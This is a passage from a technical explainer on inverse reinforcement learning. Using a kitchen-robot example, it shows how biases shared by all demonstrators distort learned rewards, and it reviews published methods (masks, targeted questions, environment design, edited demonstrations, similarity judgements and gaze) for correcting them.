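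More demonstrations from the same people narrow the confidence interval around the wrong weight. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the weight is 1/√(n × 0.9 × 0.1) for n demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 2.85. With 10,000, it runs from 2.13 to 2.26. Both intervals exclude the true weight, which is zero.

### How much agreement is worth

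Agreement among demonstrators is evidence that a feature is part of the goal only if they would be less likely to agree on a habit. If five people act independently and each shows a goal feature 95% of the time, all five show it with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. If each shows a habit 90% of the time, all five show it with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. An engineer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should therefore be only 57% confident that the feature is part of the goal after seeing all five agree. If each person showed the habit half the time, the same agreement would justify 96% confidence.

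Those figures still assume independence. To see what happens without it, suppose each demonstrator's fitted weight differs from the true one by an error with average zero and variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The average of N such errors has variance

(1/N²)[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

As N grows, only the second term vanishes. With r = 0.3, ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent people, a hundred to 3.26, and any larger number to less than 3.33. When each person's weight on the left side was +2.20 or −2.20 with equal probability, averaging over 100 independent people cut the standard deviation to 0.22. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 1.22, and adding more people could not bring it below 1.20.

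Correlation also undermines the search for unanimous features. Twelve independent demonstrators were enough to keep the expected number of false agreements below 0.05 among 100 coin-toss features. Suppose instead that, for each feature, there is a 30% chance that everybody copied it from the same source, which makes the correlation 0.3. On average, about 30 irrelevant features will be unanimous, however many people demonstrate the task.

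An engineer cannot estimate r from how much the demonstrators differ. The expected variance between their fitted weights is s²(1 − r), which leaves out the error they share. If r were 1, all the demonstrators would have identical weights and the estimate would look perfect.

### Where a shared bias comes from

Several quite different histories could lie behind the same 90%.

Demonstrators can share a bias because they had the same training. A and B learned to operate the arm from one instructor, who usually went left when showing them how, and they copied that route along with everything else. Adding eight more of the instructor's pupils would only add more demonstrations of the same route.

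Demonstrators can share a bias because they have the same physical limits. When they guide the arm by hand from the left end of the table, for example, they have to stretch to reach across to the right, and they manage it only one time in ten. The robot can make this reach without difficulty when it moves by itself, but it has learned a reward for avoiding it.

When all the recordings come from one room, its layout can bias every demonstrator in the same way. If a chair blocks the right side in 80% of the recordings and people choose at random when the way is clear, they go left in 80% + 10% = 90% of attempts. The learned weight on going left falls to zero if the engineer tells the algorithm which routes were open each time, because only the attempts with a free choice are informative and those split evenly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*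 (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about the available choices had catastrophic effects in some cases. Using a single camera view or set of objects can similarly bias what the algorithm learns about appearance, as the fixed cube colours did in the test by Hwang and colleagues.

Suppose all the demonstrators mistakenly believe a cat is asleep on the right side, when it actually left an hour ago. Going left is sensible given that belief, but the learner sees only people avoiding an empty space.

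*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes an experiment in which ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players shared a tendency to misjudge the effect of gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. An algorithm that assumed they were competent pilots would presumably place the pad too close to where they crashed, and more players with the same misconception would not correct it.

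Demonstrators can appear to share a bias when they all use information that the learner lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who check each patient's blood pressure before choosing between two treatments. The quarter of patients whose pressure is low get Treatment A and the rest get Treatment B, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Maximum-entropy IRL would then give Treatment B an advantage of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. Data from any other hospital with similar patients would give the same result if it also left out blood pressure. Econometricians have long allowed for this possibility by assuming that the analyst observes only part of what the decision-maker observes. Someone who always takes the best action can therefore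 appear to choose at random, as Rawat and Rust explain.

The selection of recordings can make unbiased demonstrators look biased. A and B actually go left half the time. When they go right, the arm usually blocks the camera, and whoever prepares the dataset discards eight out of nine of those recordings. Of the recordings that remain, 90% show them going left, but a study of their behaviour outside the dataset would find no bias.

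Benac and colleagues have a method for estimating how much information is missing. It gives each patient's record n its own list of adjustments zₙ, which raise or lower the reward for each treatment in particular regions of the recorded data. The aim is to

minimise Σ‖zₙ‖, subject to the mismatch between the doctors' actions and the best policy being at most ζ,

where ζ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. In practice, the algorithm first fits one reward for everybody with all the adjustments at zero. It then freezes that reward and looks for small adjustments that explain the remaining behaviour. Benac and colleagues report that the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information in their experiments and that removing unimportant measurements had little effect. They applied the method to simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive-care records.

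The calculation assumes that the doctors act almost optimally, and it detects only missing information that varies. If every patient had low blood pressure, every doctor would choose Treatment A. An ordinary reward for Treatment A would then fit the data perfectly, and the adjustments would be zero. Likewise, if the chair in the kitchen never moved, the calculation would not detect that anything was missing.

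### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

A liking for the left side, an instructor's habit and an imaginary cat can all produce identical recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result about this ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observed policy is π = p(R). They assume the learner already knows π in every state, so further observation cannot help.

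Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The table shows three planner-reward pairs that fit whatever a person does.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for the rest |
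| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for the rest |

In the kitchen, A and B may like the left side, be indifferent to it and go there out of habit, or dislike it but be very bad at avoiding it.

A natural reply is that the last explanation is absurd and a learner should prefer simple ones. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Their argument has three steps.

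1. Any pair that fits can generate π, by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a few extra lines, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. Anyone who has a program for π can build each pair in the table by adding a few lines. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its input leaves behaviour unchanged. This also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of what people want is about as simple as its exact opposite.

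The argument requires a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human goals and errors would be considerably longer than the pairs in the table. Such an account would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and the same person sometimes judges differently on different occasions. If the claim about length were false, the realistic account might be as simple as the three pairs, but it could not be much simpler. The third step does not depend on this claim.

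This ambiguity is worse than the usual kind in IRL, because watching the person in more environments does not necessarily reduce it. The learner needs assumptions about people's goals or rationality that cannot come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. The invariance penalty also relies on such an assumption, that differences between demonstrators are irrelevant to the goal, but this assumption does not apply to behavior that all the demonstrators share.

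### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as they could. Their main assumption was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They combined it with one of two others:

- The learner knows the true reward for some tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning on those tasks, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour elsewhere.
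- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Under the first assumption, the engineer could watch A and B do a task where the route is known not to matter. If they still went left 90% of the time, the network would learn that going left is part of how they plan, and the learner would not need a reward to explain it. This works only if they have the same habit in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may have different habits and biases in different kinds of tasks.

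They tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated demonstrators planned in six ways, five of them biased, and each had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. Each of these twelve types produced its own dataset of 8,000 demonstrations, so every demonstration in a dataset shared the same bias, if any. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it used the learned reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the risk of slipping into the wrong square. The naive one overvalues nearby rewards and does not foresee that they will tempt it.

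| Demonstrator | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed noisily optimal | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumed near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
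| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But an exact planner with the wrong assumption did best on the demonstrators without noise (last column). Most of the loss in those cases came from using a neural network to approximate planning, not from the bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, although the exact planner did much worse with noisy demonstrators.

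The rewards that scored highly in the first two rows may still have included irrelevant features. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, whatever route they take, and an optimal planner can then go there and stay. A reward that also included a small bonus for part of the route could still score well.

Another comparison illustrates the impossibility result. When the researchers removed the initial training on optimal behaviour, the learned rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, yet this version predicted actions better. For the overconfident demonstrator, it predicted 72.8% of actions correctly in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.7% for the version that started from optimal planning. It had learned a combination of planner and reward that described the behaviour well, even though the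 reward was almost entirely wrong.

### How wrong the model of the demonstrator can be

Other researchers have kept the standard models of behaviour and worked out which errors those models can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers three models, assuming unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Tolerated if the learner needs only the right best policies | Tolerated if it needs the right ranking of all policies |
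|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann: the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value | Any behaviour in which people try every action and choose the best ones most often | A wrong guess about how noisy people are |
| Maximum causal entropy: people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong guess about the size of the bonus |

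Under the condition in the Boltzmann row, a shared bias does little harm if it only makes people less reliable. Suppose the right side is better, but a habit leads people to go left 40% of the time. They still choose the right side more often, so the learner will recover the correct best policy. A bias that breaks a tie, however, will look like a preference. In the cup example, the two routes are equally good, so the condition requires people to choose them equally often, and even a habit of going left 51% of the time violates it.

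Hong and colleagues asked how the size of the error depends on the size of the bias. They measured the bias by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They first showed that, for any dataset with continuous actions, one can construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the learned one. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset, and they consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

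Their second result is more encouraging. If θ* lists the true reward parameters and θ̃ the learned ones, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour).

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make somebody who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best.

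The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrators. In the kitchen, the divergence between going left 90% of the time and choosing at random is 0.37, and the squared error in the weight is 4.8. Adding a thousand more people with the same habit changes neither figure. The bound shrinks only if the engineer finds a better model of how people choose routes.

The Lunar Lander experiment tested this with the ten players' data. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all the players and treated it as the real human behaviour. The learner had to infer only the horizontal position of the pad, and it modelled the demonstrator as a mixture of this human policy and a nearly optimal one. As the share of the human policy increased, the error in the pad's position fell, and the researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a badly wrong reward. Simulated demonstrators with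 false beliefs about the controls, short-sighted planning or incomplete training gave similar results. In the human test, though, the researchers could build the better model from the players' behaviour because they knew where the pads were. An engineer who does not know the goal would have to get that model from somewhere else.

Skalse and Abate (2024) object to several parts of this analysis. They point out that squared distance is a poor measure of error, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They add that many rewards usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds.

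They measured the error with STARC instead, where a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means that the rewards are opposites. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the two noisy models in the table, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a distance close to 1. In the route example, if the route were the only thing in the reward, people would go left 50.25% of the time with a weight of +0.01 and 49.75% of the time with a weight of −0.01, so a habit too weak for anyone to notice could reverse the sign of the weight.

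Assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can also lead to a distance of about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. For example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.96 when the true one is 0.95. A learned reward could give 960 for entering the left side and subtract 1,000 for leaving on the next step. At 0.96 the two cancel, so they don't affect the fit. At 0.95 the penalty is worth only 950, so each visit adds 10, more than three times the weight on the cup. Small errors in the assumed effects of actions can cause equally large distances.

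These are worst cases over every possible reward function. A reward function with only two weights, one for the cup and one for the left side, cannot contain a reward of 960 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one stays among the candidates. The two groups' conclusions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues' human experiment had one unknown number, while a neural network that takes raw images as input can fit the data in far more misleading ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar overall conclusion about sensitivity. It adds that, under the two noisy models, little ambiguity remains if the reward is judged in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

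A bias can even help the learner, if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner finds out nothing about the rewards by watching. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one is larger. But a learner that mistook the optimist for a rational person could draw the wrong conclusion about the danger.

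### Finding people and places that differ

To expose a shared bias, the engineer has to vary whatever caused it. Suppose D learned to operate the arm elsewhere, reaches the cup as often as A and B, and goes left half the time. Subtracting D's condition under the invariance penalty from A's leaves 0.4·w_d = 0, so a strict penalty removes w_d, the weight on the left side. Pooling the three people equally only lowers that weight from 2.20 to 1.19. Recruiting 98 more people with A's habit instead of D would leave it at 2.20 under either method.

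The right change depends on the cause.

| Cause | More of the same | A change that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One instructor | More of the instructor's pupils | People who learned elsewhere |
| Limited reach | More people guiding the arm by hand | Remote control, or standing at the other end of the table |
| A chair on the right | More people in the same kitchen | Moving the chair |
| Belief in a sleeping cat | More people who believe it | Showing them that the cat has gone |
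| An unrecorded measurement | More records without it | Recording it for a sample of cases |
| Discarded recordings | More recordings through the same filter | Keeping a random sample of all attempts |

The engineer has to suspect a cause before testing it, and a new demonstrator who differs in the wrong way can make the learned reward less accurate. If the cat really is asleep on the right and D has not noticed it, D's demonstrations will cause the penalty to remove a preference that belongs in the reward. So D should have the same goal and information as the others, and differ only in the suspected habit.

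Changing the environment can show whether something in the room causes the shared bias, but it may not distinguish a habit from a preference. If A and B still go left once the chair is gone, they may like that side or just be used to it. The engineer could measure how strongly they favour the left route by making it longer until they switch. But a strong habit and a mild preference could give the same measurement, so the engineer would still need to ask them or get evidence about the goal from another source.

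## Adding information that the demonstrations do not contain

A and B both go round the left side of the table in 90% of attempts, and their demonstrations can't show whether they do so on purpose. Either of them could clear this up by saying "Bring me the cup, and take whatever route you like." The engineer then has to translate that sentence into a change in the reward.

### Instructions that mark what matters

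*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) adds an instruction to each demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop." The robot carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. Each state is a list of 19 numbers. Twelve give the gripper's position and rotation, and seven give the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. GPT-4o, a language model, takes the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers and returns a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if the jth number matters for the instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

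The reward network takes both the state s and the instruction ℓ as inputs. Training minimises

L_IRL + λ E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ],

where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to its jth component, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum runs over the states in a demonstration. The network pays a penalty whenever changing a component marked irrelevant changes the reward. It pays nothing for using components marked relevant.

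In the cup example, suppose each trajectory is a single state with two components, g (reaching the cup) and d (going left), and the mask marks d as irrelevant. The random number averages one half, so the penalty is λ|w_d|/2, which is the ℓ1 penalty applied only to the masked feature. With λ = 0.8, it reduces w_d from 2.20 to zero and leaves the cup's weight at 2.94. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty of the same strength would reduce the cup's weight to 0.20. The mask doesn't require any demonstration that goes right, so an instruction can correct a habit that all the demonstrators share.

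The correction works only if "going left" is a separate input. If the state contains only coordinates, the gripper's position determines both which side it is on and whether it reaches the cup, so masking the position would also hide the goal. A mask over the 19 numbers can remove the laptop's effect on the reward, but not the effect of a habitual curve in the gripper's path.

### Why a penalty works better than deletion

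A simpler approach is to set every component marked irrelevant to zero before passing the input to the network. This works well if the masks are correct. But if a mask wrongly marks the cup as irrelevant, the reward for that instruction can't depend on the cup, no matter how many demonstrations end with the robot holding it.

With the penalty, the demonstrations can outweigh an occasional mistake. Suppose the language model wrongly marks the cup as irrelevant for one demonstration in ten. With λ = 0.8, the cup's weight falls only from 2.94 to 2.31. If every mask contained the mistake, the weight would fall to 0.20, and with λ above 0.9 it would be zero, the same as if the feature had been deleted.

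Hwang and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. They defined preferences over five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A preference could favour high values of each feature, favour low values or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations, excluding the one that ignores every feature. The baseline was the same reward network with the instruction as an input but no mask. To perform as well as the penalised version, the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as much data, and deletion needed up to 33% more. With masks from the language model, deletion performed poorly even with more demonstrations.

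For the test on a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick a trajectory from a test set and measured its regret, the amount of true reward it lost compared with the best trajectory available. Average regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's with correct masks and 44.8% lower with masks from the language model. The learned rewards therefore ranked ordinary trajectories better than the baseline's did. The test doesn't establish what a policy would do if it were free to search for new behaviour, because a robot choosing from a fixed set can't discover that circling earns a high reward.

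The gap between 59.4% and 44.8% comes from errors in the masks. The table shows how accurate the masks were for instructions about a single object. Precision is the share of components the model marked as relevant that actually were, and recall is the share of relevant components that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.789 | 1.000 |
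| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Even with clear instructions, about one in five of the components marked relevant was a distractor, and with ambiguous instructions nearly half were. The penalty doesn't apply to those components, so the reward can still depend on them. If the mask for the cup task marked the left side as relevant half the time, λ = 0.8 would lower the left side's weight only to 0.85.

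The clarified instructions came from a second language model, GPT-5. It received the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and suggested what the person might have meant by departing from that path. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions removed many distractors from the masks, but it also makes the masks depend on the demonstrators' habits again. If everybody takes the same unnecessary detour, the model will suggest preferences that could explain it.

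### Asking about features that demonstrators neglect

People giving instructions mention only what they think of, and their demonstrations can also leave out things they care about. Someone carrying a full cup past a sleeping cat may concentrate on the cup and pass the cat at a different distance each time, although they would be upset if a robot woke it. Methods that reward consistency across demonstrations would treat the cat as irrelevant.

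Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that can ask about such features. Their model of the demonstrator gives every feature its own level of attention:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where θᵢ is the feature's true weight and βᵢ measures how carefully the person attends to it. Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ. A person who doesn't care about the cat (θ = 0) and one who cares but isn't paying attention (β = 0) therefore produce the same demonstrations.

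The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators, some of whom optimise the feature and some of whom ignore it. Choose the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances together.
3. Name those features to the person, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and request more demonstrations that focus on them.
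4. Fit one reward to both groups of demonstrations with different attention levels. For the named features, β is low in the first group and high in the second. For the others, it is the other way round.

Suppose the distance at which simulated demonstrators pass the cat has a standard deviation of 5 cm when they attend to it and 15 cm when they ignore it. If the standard deviation across ten real demonstrations is 10 cm and the distances are roughly normal, the odds are about 450 to 1 that the person wasn't attending to the cat.

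The fourth step matters because the first group of demonstrations would otherwise weaken the effect of those given after the question. Suppose the person avoids the cat in 50% of the first ten demonstrations and in 90% of ten more after the question. Pooling the two groups gives an average of 70% and a weight of 0.85. If β for the cat is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, only the second group counts and the weight is 2.20.

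In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of four relevant features in ten demonstrations, then provided up to five more. The robot generally recovered the reward faster with targeted requests than with requests about randomly chosen features. This held even when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and used GPT-5.2 to filter them out first. However, the simulated demonstrators followed the attention model exactly and switched their attention whenever the robot asked.

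The results with real people were less clear-cut. Twelve participants each taught a real robot arm in three ways: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. The named feature was always the right one, so the study tested the effect of naming a feature but not the method for choosing it. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when participants watched the robot's attempt.

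Most of that advantage came from the fourth step. When Merker and colleagues fitted the same demonstrations without separate attention levels, naming the feature led to a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the attention levels to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question is still useful because without it the engineer doesn't know which feature the person was attending to. After only watching the robot's attempt, participants often misidentified the feature it had neglected.

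The wording was also ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop, while others kept as far away as they could. Naming the feature didn't reduce the reported workload. Five of the 12 participants liked it best, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

This method can recover a goal that every demonstrator neglected, provided their neglect makes the feature vary. It can't expose a habit that they all share. Going left 90% of the time looks like careful attention to the left side, so the robot would never ask about it. An engineer who suspects a shared habit needs to ask about features that vary suspiciously little. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters at all before collecting more demonstrations, and for a habit like this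 one, that simpler question would be the useful one. (It wouldn't have helped in their study, because they had told participants in advance that all four features mattered.)

### Choosing where the demonstration happens

Rather than asking a question in words, the engineer can change the kitchen so that what people do there answers it. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm choose the changes. It keeps a probability distribution P over possible rewards and looks for the environment in which its uncertainty would cost the most. For an environment T and a policy π, the expected loss is

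BR(T, π) = E_{R∼P}[ best achievable return under R in T − return of π under R in T ].

The algorithm finds the policy with the smallest expected loss in each environment, then picks the environment where that smallest loss is largest:

max over T of min over π of BR(T, π).

Suppose two rewards for the kitchen robot are equally probable. One depends only on the cup, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 for going left. The engineer can put obstacles on the left to make that route harder to take, and the robot has to choose a route without knowing which reward is correct.

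| Extra cost of the left route | Expected loss from going left | Expected loss from going right | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the original kitchen, going left is an optimal choice under both rewards, so watching people go left there doesn't help distinguish the two. With a penalty of 0.50, going right is an optimal choice under both. The algorithm picks a penalty of 0.25, where the two rewards disagree and a mistake loses the same amount of reward either way. If the demonstrator now goes right, the bonus becomes less probable. The algorithm avoids impossible layouts through the same calculation, because if nobody can reach the cup, all policies do equally well and the loss is close to zero.

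In a maze task with three goals and patches of lava, the algorithm found all three goals after two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Repeating demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some of those mazes had no route to any goal.

The researchers tested a version for larger problems that used adversarial IRL as the underlying method and selected from 20 altered versions of each task. Every method received 50 demonstrations, and the researchers trained new policies on each learned reward in ten further versions of the task. The table shows the true reward these policies earned, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

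| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copied actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments helped on the maze and Swimmer. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choices did at least as well, so the benefit there came from having several environments rather than from selecting them. The changes to Swimmer's body and gravity hardly affected a policy that simply copied the expert, and this policy outperformed every learned reward. None of these tests included a deliberately added distractor, although the changes would break some correlations between incidental features and success.

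A designed environment can correct a bias that comes from the room, but it can't separate a habit from a preference. The ambiguity will also remain if the engineer's list of possible kitchens includes none where the left route has a disadvantage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when the largest expected loss reaches zero, the average of the remaining rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment on the list, but they don't guarantee this for environments outside it.

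### Editing a demonstration and asking about the change

Moving furniture for each demonstration takes effort, and an edited image may do the same job. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, start with a robot that has already learned a task and fails in somebody's home. The owner demonstrates the task once. Software then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act correctly:

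minimise the number of changed concepts, subject to |aₜ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t,

where aₜ is the robot's action in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the owner's action, and a concept is a property such as an object's colour or shape. If the robot drops a glass mug but would have handled a ceramic one correctly, the software shows the owner that version and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, it copies the demonstration with every other material it can generate, keeps the actions the same, and trains the robot on the copies.

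Peng and colleagues updated a policy this way, but edited copies would also help when fitting a reward. Suppose the lamp is on in 90% of the cup demonstrations. If each recording appears once with the lamp on and once with it off, the lamp is on in 50% of the data, and the gradient no longer pushes the reward to favour either state.

A pilot study first tested whether people need this help. Five people tried to list the concepts relevant to a task without seeing an edited version, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. For example, someone whose goal object happened to be a pan didn't think to say that it had to be a pan.

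In the main study, 20 people diagnosed failures in three simulated environments. They identified the cause significantly more often when they saw an edited demonstration, and the difference was largest in the environment with the most shapes and colours. The researchers also tested whether people would object to an edit that changed something important, such as replacing the blue object the task required with a red one. People objected 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot could have learned to ignore a feature that mattered.

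Edited copies can correct a bias in appearance that all the recordings share, such as the same lamp lighting every demonstration, but they can't correct a shared route. The method reuses the demonstrator's actions, and actions that go left are wrong for a recording of the right side. The software also needs a list of concepts that might matter and a way to edit them convincingly. In this study, the researchers supplied both, and the software tried the possible edits one by one.

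### Similarity judgements and gaze

People who can't list the relevant features may still recognise when two attempts are alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three robot trajectories at a time and asked which two were most similar. A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training minimises

max( ‖φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)‖² − ‖φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₃)‖² + α, 0 ),

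where τ₁ and τ₂ are the similar pair and α is a margin. They add the same term with τ₁ and τ₂ swapped. The loss pulls the similar pair together and pushes the third trajectory away. A second network then learns a reward from φ(τ), using each person's preferences between trajectories.

For the kitchen robot, the engineer could show A one attempt that goes left and gets the cup, one that goes right and gets it, and one that goes left and misses it. If A judges the two successes to be the most similar pair, training makes φ less sensitive to the route. Even a person who always goes left can make this judgement, so similarity judgements can correct a shared habit if people don't mistake the habit for part of the goal.

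In a study with ten people, who each answered 100 of these questions, the resulting φ predicted the two true features twice as well as a network with random weights. Rewards built on it also ranked trajectories more accurately, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. These rewards were about as accurate for people who hadn't helped train φ as for those who had. But the researchers had told participants about the two features beforehand, which made irrelevant differences easier to ignore. Some participants found that their judgement changed with the viewing angle, and some didn't know how to weigh one feature against the other.

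In the simulations, networks trained first on preferences often did worse than the random network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that merely correlated with the preferred trajectories. Similarity questions partly avoid this problem because they don't refer to a particular task. For the same reason, φ has to keep any feature that matters in some task, such as the distance to the cat, and the later preferences must determine whether it matters in this one.

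Gaze costs the demonstrator even less effort, since an eye tracker can record it during the task. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, added it to a reward network that learns from ranked demonstrations of Atari games. Their extra loss compares a map g of where people look with a map f of where the network's last image layer is most active:

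Σ g log(g/f), summed over the image.

The loss was meant to penalise the network only for missing what people look at. But f has to sum to 1, so activity elsewhere also increases the loss. If half the network's activity is on a lamp that nobody looks at, and the rest is distributed exactly as people's gaze is, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Gaze raised the scores of policies trained on these rewards by 390% on average over 20 games. An average of percentages can depend heavily on a few games where the original score was very low, and this test had no known distractor. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) added one by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. They trained networks to copy actions, without learning a reward, and penalised the squared difference between the activity map and the gaze map. With the distractor present, this penalty improved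 the average score over 15 games by 27.1% compared with plain copying, while the loss that Saran and colleagues proposed improved it by 0.8%. The distractor still reduced the gaze-trained network's score in the game Demon Attack from 1,123 to 437.

Gaze data can help a learner ignore a lamp that is on in every recording if nobody looks at it. The learner would probably still treat a shared route as relevant, because people who go left also look left. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts sometimes look at distractors.

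### Biases of the language model

A language model can reduce the effect of the demonstrators' shared bias but add a bias of its own. If the same model writes the masks for all the demonstrations, its mistakes appear in all the masks, regardless of who gave the demonstrations. Asking the model to write them again is unlikely to help much. Over five runs, the average precision of the masks for ambiguous instructions had a standard error of only 0.003, so the model made about as many mistakes each time, though they may have been different ones.

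Some of the model's apparent judgement also comes from the people who write its instructions. Hwang and colleagues told it which way the gripper's axes pointed and to consider horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person. These hints make sense for handing over a mug. But if someone wants the robot to keep a mug below a child's face, height matters, and the horizontal-distance hint could lead the model to mask height in every demonstration.

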